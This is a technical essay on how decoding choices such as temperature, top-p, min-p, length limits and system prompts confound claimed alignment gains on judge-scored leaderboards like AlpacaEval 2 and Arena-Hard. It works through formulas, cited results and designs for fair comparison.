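# How Decoding Choices Confound Claimed Alignment Improvements on Judge-Scored Leaderboards

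## How language-model judges score answers and how answers are generated

LLM-as-a-judge evaluation measures the quality of a language model's answers by having another language model, the judge, compare or grade them. Developers use judges for open-ended requests, such as drafting a cover letter or explaining a tax rule, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key. Several public leaderboards rank models by judge scores. Researchers who propose new alignment methods, which aim to make a model more helpful, honest and safe, often cite a rise on these leaderboards as their main evidence of success.

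A judge score depends on the trained model, the decoding method used to generate its answers, and the kinds of answers the judge tends to score highly.

### What the training does, and why its results go to a judge

A language model starts out as a text predictor. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning they train it to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation they take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, minimises this quantity over many pairs:

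$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (typically the fine-tuned model from the previous stage), β is a scaling constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The formula depends only on the probabilities of stored answers, not on how a user later generates text from the model.

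*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes an "avalanche" of preference-optimisation methods after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many papers on these methods report judge scores and little or nothing else, and their abstracts claim better instruction following, less harm, better reasoning and more accurate answers.

Much of the appeal of language-model judges is that they are cheaper and faster than human annotators. The PyPI documentation for *AlpacaEval*, a popular benchmark, estimates that 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours of a worker's time. An early GPT-4 judge made the same number of comparisons for under $14 in 24 minutes. The documentation also warns that AlpacaEval does not measure the harm a model could cause and should not settle whether to release one. This limitation matters when a paper offers an AlpacaEval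 score as evidence of alignment.

### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fixed prompts, which its developers chose to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open assistant. One of them is "How did US states get their names?"

The tested model writes an answer of at most 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This answer is compared with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) wrote once and that is reused for every tested model. The software puts the two answers in random order, because judges can favour whichever comes first, and inserts them into a template that asks which is better. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, replies with a single token that names one of the two. AlpacaEval 2 takes the probability that the judge assigned to each possible reply and records the tested model's share, rather than counting the reply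 as a win or a loss. If the judge assigns 70% to the tested model's answer and 30% to the baseline, the prompt contributes 0.7 to the tested model's score.

The win rate is the average of these numbers over all prompts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m,z_b,x)\right]$$

where *z_m* and *z_b* are the answers of the tested model *m* and the baseline *b* to prompt *x*, and *f* is the judge's probability of preferring *z_m*. A model that meets itself scores 50%. The leaderboard also gives a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the score would be if both answers were equally long.

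The documentation includes a sample verdict on the state-names prompt, in which a variant of the judge that writes out its reasons compared an answer from GPT-4, the tested model, with the baseline. The judge chose the baseline for its coverage and layout, crediting it with "bold headings for each category and a wider range of examples". It called GPT-4's answer accurate but less comprehensive.

Each win rate comes with a standard error, which reached 1.7 points on the sample leaderboard for AlpacaEval's first version. This error reflects the spread of verdicts across prompts and does not measure how far the score would move if the developer generated the answers with different settings.

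### Other judge benchmarks, and the human votes behind them

Arena-Hard-Auto uses 500 harder prompts that its developers took from real conversations. According to Feuer and colleagues, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then reasons through the two candidates and gives a verdict on a five-point scale that runs from the first being much better to the second being much better. It does this twice per prompt, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, so there are 1,000 verdicts for each tested model. When Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of this procedure, the baseline and the wording of the judge's template affected the results most.

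MT-Bench has only 80 prompts in eight categories, each with a follow-up question. In its standard form, the judge grades each answer alone on a scale from 1 to 10, rather than against a baseline. The coarse grades separate models poorly. When LMSYS (2024), the research group that launched Arena-Hard-Auto, compared 20 top models, 22.6% of model pairs had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals on MT-Bench, compared with 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto.

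WildBench, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations with chatbots. Its judge works through a checklist written for each task. It can grade an answer on its own from 1 to 10 or compare it with answers from three baseline models.

The table gives the original settings of the first three benchmarks, taken from *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026). Arena-Hard has had two versions.

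| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline answers from | Original judge | Judge's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | the same GPT-4 Turbo | probability of preferring one answer |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | five-level verdict, both orders |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 by default, Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | five-level verdict, with style control |
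| MT-Bench | 80, multi-turn | none for single-answer grading | GPT-4 | grade from 1 to 10 |

These automatic judges all substitute for human evaluation, which is slower. Chatbot Arena, which began at LMSYS in 2023 and later became a company under the names LMArena and Arena, ranks models by human votes. According to LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Dubois and colleagues treat its leaderboard as a "silver standard" for automatic judges to approximate. They add that internet users may attend more to surface features than to factual accuracy, and that live voting is too expensive to use during model development.

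A list of votes is not yet a ranking, since no two models face the same opponents equally often. Arena's *FAQ* names the Bradley-Terry model as the tool that turns votes into ratings. It gives each model a single strength *s* and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, holding one model's strength fixed as a reference point. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 174, puts them on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64% of votes between them. Leads at the top are often smaller. In the example output for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, the first and tenth models score 1124 and 1061, so the first would beat the tenth in roughly 59% of votes.

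Arena-Hard-Auto applies the same formula to its judge's verdicts. In both cases, giving each model a single strength is a major simplification. Feuer and colleagues point out that preferences between texts do not have to be transitive. If model A's answers tend to beat B's, B's tend to beat C's, and C's tend to beat A's, no set of strengths can fit all three results. For the same reason, a model's win rate against one baseline may not predict its win rate against another.

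### From weights to text

All of this begins with finished answers, and a trained model does not determine its answer uniquely. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. *T* is the temperature, one of several decoding settings. Developers choose these settings to control how a trained model generates text, without changing its weights.

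Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. The effect compounds because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every step had these same probabilities, the chance of picking the most likely token twenty times in a row would be about 0.03% at temperature 1 and about 6% at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding is the limiting case, in which the most likely token is always chosen, and software usually uses it when the temperature is set to 0.

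Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales them to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.8 and temperature 1, the leading token's probability of 0.67 is below the threshold, so top-p also keeps the second token, and the rescaled probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 0.5, the leading token's probability is above the threshold, so top-p keeps only that token and the step becomes greedy. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the leading token's. With a fraction of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.13 at temperature 1, which leaves two tokens, and 0.17 at temperature 0.5, which leaves one. These figures assume the software applies the temperature first. Some programs apply it last, and then the same settings can keep a different set of tokens.

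A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that the text already contains. The common form divides positive logits by a constant slightly above 1 and multiplies negative logits by the same constant. If the leading token in the example has already appeared, a penalty of 1.2 lowers its logit from 2 to 1.67 and its probability at temperature 1 from 0.67 to 0.59. This helps when a model gets stuck in a loop, but it equally penalizes words that are reasonable to repeat, such as the name of the answer's subject.

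The length limit stops generation after a fixed number of tokens, even if the answer is incomplete. AlpacaFarm, the research tool from which AlpacaEval grew, stopped answers at 300 tokens. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 for both the tested models and the baseline, and according to its documentation, AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval scores are not comparable. A developer can also generate several answers and submit only the one that a scoring model ranks highest, which is called best-of-n.

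### Judges and baselines in 2026

The original AlpacaEval 2 judge is a model from 2023, and papers still rely on it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyPO, a modified DPO, as a better way to align models with human preferences. Its main result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, with gpt-4-1106-preview as the judge. Relative gains look large when the starting point is low. For a Mistral 7B model that started from raw pretrained weights, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, a gain of six points, or 76% in relative terms. For a Llama 3 8B model that already had instruction training, it rose from 31.5% to 35.2%.

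Decoding in that study differs by benchmark and by model. On AlpacaEval, Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 for the Mistral models trained from raw weights, 0.5 for the instruction-tuned Mistral models and 0.9 for Llama 3. On Arena-Hard, they decoded greedily. The results on the two benchmarks therefore differ in decoding as well as in prompts and baseline.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, by Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), uses the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, but with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and the same model before preference training as the baseline. Its best win rate, 94.84% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, therefore doesn't show how that model would compare with GPT-4 Turbo. Haldar and colleagues decoded greedily with a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning that without sampling noise, any difference could be attributed to what the model learned.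 Greedy decoding does remove that noise, but the results show only how the models compare under that one decoding setting.

Open-weight judges, which anyone can download and run, are a newer option. Lushtaku and colleagues reran the standard benchmarks with Google's Gemma 4 31B, partly because companies can alter or withdraw closed judges without notice. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which several benchmarks had used, was already being retired. Gemma scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability, so that a two-point lead counts as about 0.65 of a win. Under this judge, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, won 78% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1, but 50% on Arena-Hard v2.0, where both the prompts and the baselines are newer. The AlpacaEval result suggests that the benchmark's baseline has become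 dated. The EvalScope evaluation toolkit, according to its *Alpaca Eval* documentation, still uses GPT-4 Turbo as both default judge and baseline, and does not support the length-controlled score.

Papers that claim an alignment improvement usually report a higher win rate for the new training method than for the old one. The increase could come from the weights, the decoding or the judge's preferences.

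## What it means for a decoding choice to confound an alignment claim

To separate these sources, it helps to write a judge score as a function of everything that goes into it:

$$S = S(\theta, d, J, P)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *d* the decoding setting, *J* the judge with its template and baseline answers, and *P* the set of prompts. The claim that training improved a model is a claim about θ, so it amounts to the difference

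$$\Delta_{\text{train}}(d)=S(\theta_{\text{new}},d,J,P)-S(\theta_{\text{old}},d,J,P)$$

with the same *d*, *J* and *P* on both sides. The gain is a function of *d* because nothing guarantees that training helps equally under every setting.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models have these win rates under two decoding settings. The numbers are invented.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
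| Old model | 20 | 26 |
| New model | 24 | 31 |

A team copies the old model's score of 20 from a leaderboard, where its developers used decoding setting A. The team then evaluates its own new model under setting B, scores 31, and reports a gain of 11 points. Training accounts for 4 of those points if both models use A, and for 5 if both use B. The change of setting accounts for the remaining 7 or 6. The two splits differ because the new model gains one point more from setting B than the old one does, and neither split is more correct.

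The error can also hide an improvement. If the team had run the new model under A and copied an old score from B, it would have reported a loss of 2 points.

The decoding setting can even change which of two real models scores higher. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were almost level on Arena-Hard under greedy decoding, at 23.7% and 23.5%. With sampling at temperature 1, Llama led by 18.4% to 16.1%.

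A study can use several decoding settings without confounding its comparisons. Yuan and colleagues chose different temperatures for different model families, but they compared HyPO with DPO within each family. Decoding would confound that comparison only if the two methods used different settings within a family.

### Confounding, mediation, noise, selection and gaming

In the invented example, the team's project affects the score along two causal paths. In the first, the project produces new weights, which change the answers and therefore the judge's verdict. In the second, the project introduces setting B, which also changes the answers and the verdict. Decoding is a confounder here because it differs between the compared systems and affects the score independently of training. Giving both models the same setting closes the second path.

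It leaves a third path open, from training to longer answers to a more favourable verdict. Length is then a mediator, because training did cause the score to rise. That rise belongs in Δ_train, but it is an improvement only if readers benefit from the extra text. Dubois and colleagues describe a judge's verdict as a mix of a direct effect of answer quality and indirect effects through features such as length. Their length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of swapping one model for the other while holding the length difference at zero.

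Dubois and colleagues call length a "confounder" in some places and a "mediator" in others, and it can be either. A higher length limit produces longer answers without any training, and DPO can produce longer answers under the same limit. A regression that subtracts the contribution of length subtracts it in both cases, so readers can't tell from the corrected score alone whether the limit or DPO made the answers longer.

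Sampling noise is the variation between runs with identical weights and settings. Song and colleagues generated 16 sets of AlpacaEval answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 points, and the best run beat the worst by 2.8 points. If two models vary this much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a reported gain of 2 points is weak evidence of improvement. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove the effect of a confounder.

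Picking the best of several noisy scores biases the reported result upward. If a team made 16 such runs and published only the best, it could expect a score about 1.6 points above the true average, assuming roughly normal variation, even if the weights were identical to the old ones. The same happens when a team tries many settings or many saved versions of a model and reports the winner.

Gaming differs from all of these because it concerns motive. A developer may lengthen answers because the judge scores long ones higher, or because the team thought they looked better, and the score will be the same. Dubois and colleagues worried about a more elaborate attack, in which a developer could shorten answers on the prompts where the model does badly so that a length correction would attribute the losses to brevity. They adjusted their regression to prevent this. A reader needs to know what the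 developer did to interpret a score, while the motive matters mainly for how much to trust the rest of the report.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer enters one model on a leaderboard twice, at two temperatures. Based on Song and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, the two entries would score 2.4 points apart. The weights θ are the same in both, so Δ_train is zero. Both scores are accurate, but it would be a mistake to attribute the gap to the weights.

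A system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's request, is a less clear-cut case. It is not strictly a decoding setting, because it changes the model's probabilities rather than the way software draws from them. But for attribution it belongs with *d*, because it leaves the weights unchanged and a researcher can give it to either model. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "Answer with as much detail as possible", its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. An instruction to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. A company that ships its model with the first prompt can fairly report 64.3% for the product, but a claim that training improved the model requires comparing both models under the same prompt.

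Training can also produce the same behaviour without a prompt if the preferred answers in the data are the detailed ones. Length is then a mediator, and the gain counts as an effect of training. Because the text might be identical in both cases, a reader has to know the procedure as well as the answers to tell them apart.

In the third case, a developer has trained best-of-*N* behaviour into the weights. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method that fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-*N* answers to the training prompts. The main version picks the answer to which the model itself assigns the highest log-probability, so the selection uses no outside information. After fine-tuning, the model can produce in one draw the kind of answer that previously took *N* draws.

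This is a training gain by the definition above, because it remains when both models draw a single answer. That seems right for users, who get better answers with less computation. But the gain might vanish if the old model were allowed best-of-n, in which case training has reduced the computation needed to get good answers without making new ones possible. Readers of an alignment paper may well care whether training made new answers possible or only reduced the computation.

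### Does the same temperature mean the same thing for two models?

There is a serious objection to requiring both models to use the same decoding setting. Training usually concentrates a model's probabilities, so at temperature 1 the old model may pick many unlikely tokens while the new one hardly ever does.

The evidence for narrowing is strong. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, measured the average entropy of the next token, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For Llama-2-7B it was 1.05 on maths problems and 2.37 on news text. For the chat version of the same model it was 0.27 and 0.52. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert entropy into a "branching factor":

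$$B=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

where *H* is the entropy of a whole answer *Y* of *N* tokens. *B* is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step, and in their tests aligned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base models from which they came.

Their accuracy results show how much decoding settings can change the apparent benefit of instruction training. On science and maths questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% and its instruction-trained version 78.5%. With temperature 1 and no truncation, the scores were 63.5% and 75.9%. The apparent gain from training rose from half a point to more than 12 points, even though both models used the same settings in each comparison.

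These figures compare a raw pretrained model with a finished assistant, but most preference-optimisation papers start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The narrowing from the preference stage alone varies. On a story-writing task, Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another public training pipeline, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects fresh preference data preserved some of the breadth that was otherwise lost.

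Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found similar variation in two lines of Olmo 3 models. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity in one line and 23% in the other, and slightly increased diversity on a few maths and code tasks. The two lines used different training data, which probably explains much of the difference. So the objection applies strongly to some comparisons between fine-tuned and preference-trained models and barely to others, and researchers would have to measure entropy to know which.

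### Sharpening

In the extreme case of this objection, training only concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. The result of such training can be written down exactly.

Many alignment methods, DPO included, build on an objective that rewards good answers and penalises distance from the starting model. For one prompt, let π(*y*) be the starting model's probability of the complete answer *y*, *q*(*y*) the trained model's probability, *r*(*y*) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The trained model should maximise

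$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of *q* from π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Now let the reward be the starting model's own log-likelihood, *r*(*y*) = log π(*y*). Collecting terms gives

$$-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)^{1+1/\beta}}$$

Set α = 1 + 1/β, let *Z* be the sum of π(*y*)^α over all answers, and define π_α(*y*) = π(*y*)^α / *Z*. The expression then equals

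$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)+\beta\log Z$$

Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is largest when *q* = π_α. The ideal result of this training is therefore the original distribution over answers, raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. With β = 1, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. With β = 1/3 it becomes sixteen times as likely. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, state this result and go on to ask when sharpening improves anything other than likelihood. If *R*(α) is the average of some quality measure *r*\* under π_α, then

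$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(r^*(y),\log\pi(y)\big)$$

Sharpening improves quality only where better answers tend to be more probable. The same formula holds if *r*\* is a judge's score, so sharpening raises a win rate when the judge gives higher scores to the model's more typical answers, whatever the reason. As a check, Tomihari and Sato sharpened a model with random weights, and its accuracy stayed at zero even though its answers became more likely.

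Real preference data reflect more than likelihood. If the reward is *c* log π(*y*) plus some other quantity *s*(*y*), the same algebra gives an optimum proportional to π(*y*)^(1+*c*/β) · exp(*s*(*y*)/β), which is a sharpened distribution reweighted by *s*. We can't tell from a win rate alone how much of a gain comes from the sharpening and how much from *s*.

It is tempting to conclude that lowering the old model's temperature would reproduce the sharpening part. It would do so only approximately. Temperature 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales at every step, while π_α rescales once, over complete answers. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, an answer's probability under temperature sampling is

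$$\frac{\pi(y)^\alpha}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}$$

where *Z_t* depends on the text so far. The two distributions agree only if that product is the same for every answer.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a small example, shown here with words in place of its symbols. One possible answer begins with "Yes" and has relative weight 40. Two others begin with "Well" and have weight 25 each. Ordinary sampling starts with "Yes" 44% of the time (40 out of 90). With α = 2, the sequence-level distribution squares the weight of each full answer, giving 1,600 for "Yes" and 1,250 (625 + 625) for "Well", so "Yes" rises to 56%. Temperature 0.5 instead squares the total weight of each first word, giving 1,600 and 2,500, so "Yes" falls to 39%. Low temperature can therefore favour a first word with many less likely continuations over one that leads to the single most likely answer.

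To sample from π_α without training, Karan and Du use a slower procedure that generates a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely each version is under the model. In their maths tests, this used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. They compared it with reinforcement learning on maths problems. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.05 before training and 7.62 after, while the untrained model scored 8.59 with the new sampler. The sampler also scored higher than training for the other two models, by less than a point each. These gaps may be noise, and the training was not aimed at preferences, so this isn't a test of DPO. It does show that a change of sampling can match the judge-score gain from a training run.

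Tomihari and Sato's experiment provides real results for a two-by-two table. They drew answers to 500 maths problems from a close approximation to π_α with α = 4 and fine-tuned the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on those answers. The training data contained no information about which answers were correct. The table gives accuracy on a separate set of problems.

| | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 |
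|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.8% | 68.3% |
| After training | 64.3% | 72.2% |

Training adds 13.5 points under ordinary sampling and 3.9 at the low temperature. Lowering the temperature of the original model, with no training, adds 17.5. A paper that gave only the ordinary-sampling results would accurately report the effect of training at that setting, but its readers would probably overestimate how much the model had learned.

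Other training does more than sharpen. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature never changes the order in which a model ranks the possible next tokens, so it can't promote outputs that the model ranks low. In that study, fine-tuning gave the models a combination of valid and correctly distributed outputs that no temperature from 0.5 to 5 achieved without it. But a changed token ranking doesn't prove that training did more than sharpen, since sequence-level sharpening reverses the order of the two first words in the "Yes" and "Well" example without adding any information.

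### Three ways to compare the models

The simplest remedy is to use the same decoding setting for every model. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, sampled all 13 of their models at temperature 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. This is easy and rules out decoding as a confounder, but the result holds only for that setting, which may suit one model better. Greedy decoding isn't neutral either, although it avoids the question of what a temperature means. Shi and colleagues found that it made the base Llama-2 model repeat itself in open-ended writing, and the chat version much less so. In a greedy comparison, less repetition would therefore count as a benefit of training, even though sampling also reduces it.

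Alternatively, researchers can tune the decoding of each model separately, with the same number of attempts, and compare the best results:

$$\max_{d\in D}S(\theta_{\text{new}},d,J,P)-\max_{d\in D}S(\theta_{\text{old}},d,J,P)$$

In the invented example, this gives 31 − 26 = 5. It shows which model is better in practice when someone has taken equal care over both.

Competing methods should be tuned over the same number of settings, as a dispute over min-p illustrates. Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in 2024 and reported that it beat other sampling rules, partly on judge-scored creative writing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the judge-scored test had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling. They then ran a large sweep on a maths benchmark, repeatedly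 drew equal numbers of settings at random for each rule, and compared the best scores. Min-p did no better than the others, except on 2 of 12 models under one prompt format. This dispute was about samplers rather than trained models, but comparing a new training method at a well-tuned temperature with an old one on default settings would have the same problem.

Tuning selects the setting with the highest of several noisy scores, and that score is too high on average, so the final comparison needs fresh prompts. Shi and colleagues also found that some decoding methods lead only when researchers tune them separately for each dataset, and lose that lead under a fixed setting. Chatbot users send a mixture of requests and will not retune the settings for each one.

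The most informative design is a full curve, with each model scored over a range of settings. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) proposed this for older text generators under the name "temperature sweep", plotting the quality of the text against its diversity. Models trained by ordinary next-word prediction beat the newer adversarially trained ones everywhere on the plot. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, make the case again for small diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps rather than writing it token by token. The usual quality measure in that field is perplexity under a reference model, where lower is better, and it satisfies

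$$\text{perplexity}=\exp(\mathrm{KL}+H)$$

where KL is the generator's distance from the reference model and *H* its entropy. A generator can thus lower its perplexity just by becoming less varied. With an unchanged distance, reducing *H* by 0.3 cuts perplexity by about a quarter. Pynadath and colleagues showed that small temperature changes could completely reorder three methods, with the variety of the text still in a reasonable range.

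A judge's win rate has no such formula, but the same design can be used. Researchers can plot win rate against the measured entropy of the answers and compare two models at equal entropy, which addresses the objection that equal temperatures mean different things for different models. The curves may cross. In Pynadath and colleagues' tests, one method was best at the entropy of natural text and another was best at its perplexity. *Control the Temperature* (2025) reduces each quality–diversity curve to the area under it, which makes ranking easy but hides any crossing.

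For a claim about training, the curve is the best of these designs because it includes the results of the other two. The fixed-setting comparison uses one point on each curve, and the equal-budget comparison uses the two peaks. Most teams can also afford to measure the curve. Testing two models at seven temperatures on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts requires 11,270 verdicts. At the $14 per thousand that the benchmark's documentation gives for an early GPT-4 judge, those verdicts would cost about $160, plus the cost of generating the answers.

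## How temperature and other sampling settings move the score

In an early direct test of how decoding affects judge scores, Song and colleagues evaluated seven chat models at two temperatures. For each model, they generated one set of answers greedily (temperature 0) and 16 sets by sampling at temperature 1 with a top-p of 1, which discards no tokens. They scored every set with the benchmarks' official scripts.

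| Model | AlpacaEval 2, greedy | AlpacaEval 2, sampled | Change | Range | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, sampled | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.6 | 50.1 (0.76) | +0.5 | 2.5 | 80.1 | 75.2 (1.31) | −4.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.8 | 29.2 (0.88) | +2.4 | 2.8 | 23.5 | 18.4 (0.71) | −5.1 | 2.7 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 17.5 | 18.0 (0.91) | +0.5 | 3.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 (0.88) | −1.9 | 3.1 |
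| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 23.1 | 24.1 (0.91) | +1.0 | 3.4 | 32.8 | 27.0 (1.25) | −5.8 | 4.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 34.9 | 35.0 (0.99) | +0.1 | 3.9 | 42.8 | 40.9 (1.82) | −1.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 19.1 (2.51) | +0.9 | 8.6 | 23.7 | 16.1 (0.87) | −7.6 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 15.4 | 13.0 (1.02) | −2.4 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 12.6 (0.57) | +0.1 | 2.0 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and the Arena-Hard figures are raw win rates. The sampled columns show the average score of the 16 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The change is that average minus the greedy score, and the range is the highest score among the runs minus the lowest.

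Sampling lowered six of the Arena-Hard scores by 1.9 to 7.6 points and left Mistral's almost unchanged. On AlpacaEval, it raised six scores, but only Llama's by more than a point, and lowered Mistral's by 2.4 points.

Each greedy figure is a single score, which can be compared with the spread of the sampled scores. On AlpacaEval, the greedy score lies within about 1.1 standard deviations of the sampled average for five models. For Llama and Mistral, the gaps are 2.7 and 2.4 standard deviations, in opposite directions. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Song and colleagues' conclusion that sampling does better on AlpacaEval, namely that the effect is usually small and depends on the model. The Arena-Hard result is much firmer, since five of the six drops exceed two standard deviations and Qwen's is nearly nine.

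For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same change of setting adds 2.4 points on one benchmark and removes 5.1 on the other. If trained versions of Llama behave like the original, Yuan and colleagues used the favourable setting on both benchmarks by sampling on AlpacaEval and decoding greedily on Arena-Hard. This gives HyPO no obvious advantage over its rivals, but it makes the absolute scores hard to compare with those from other groups.

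These ranges, even Qwen's 8.6 points, are what ordinary random variation produces. Sixteen draws from a normal distribution span about 3.5 standard deviations on average, which for Qwen would be 8.9 points. The standard deviation is more useful than the range, which keeps growing as a team adds runs. Qwen's standard deviation implies that two single runs with identical weights would typically differ by about 3.5 points. Model size does not predict this noise, as the Qwen2 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters had standard deviations of only 0.77 and 0.88. Preference training does seem to reduce it. When Song and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO and related methods, AlpacaEval scores varied less between runs, as one would expect if training narrows the distribution of answers.

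### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Song and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Half of AlpacaEval's prompts are requests for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve writing or debugging code. AlpacaEval's prompts are also easier. They ran no experiment to test either reason.

Their results on WildBench, which reports scores by type of task, partly test whether the mix of tasks matters. On coding tasks, sampling lowered the score from 24.1 to 16.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 16.7 to 12.8 for Yi-1.5-6B and from 26.3 to 15.5 for Qwen2-7B. On creative tasks, the scores for Llama and Yi did not fall, but Qwen's fell by 8.2 points. The mix of tasks therefore probably explains much of the drop on Arena-Hard. It does not explain the small gains on AlpacaEval, because sampling also lowered all three models' scores on WildBench's information-seeking tasks, by 1.6, 2.3 and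 8.1 points. Those gains might come from easier prompts or from the length correction, which only the AlpacaEval figures include.

Code is especially sensitive to sampling because one unlikely token can break an otherwise correct program. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, sampling lowered Qwen2-7B's score from 83.5% to 72.0%.

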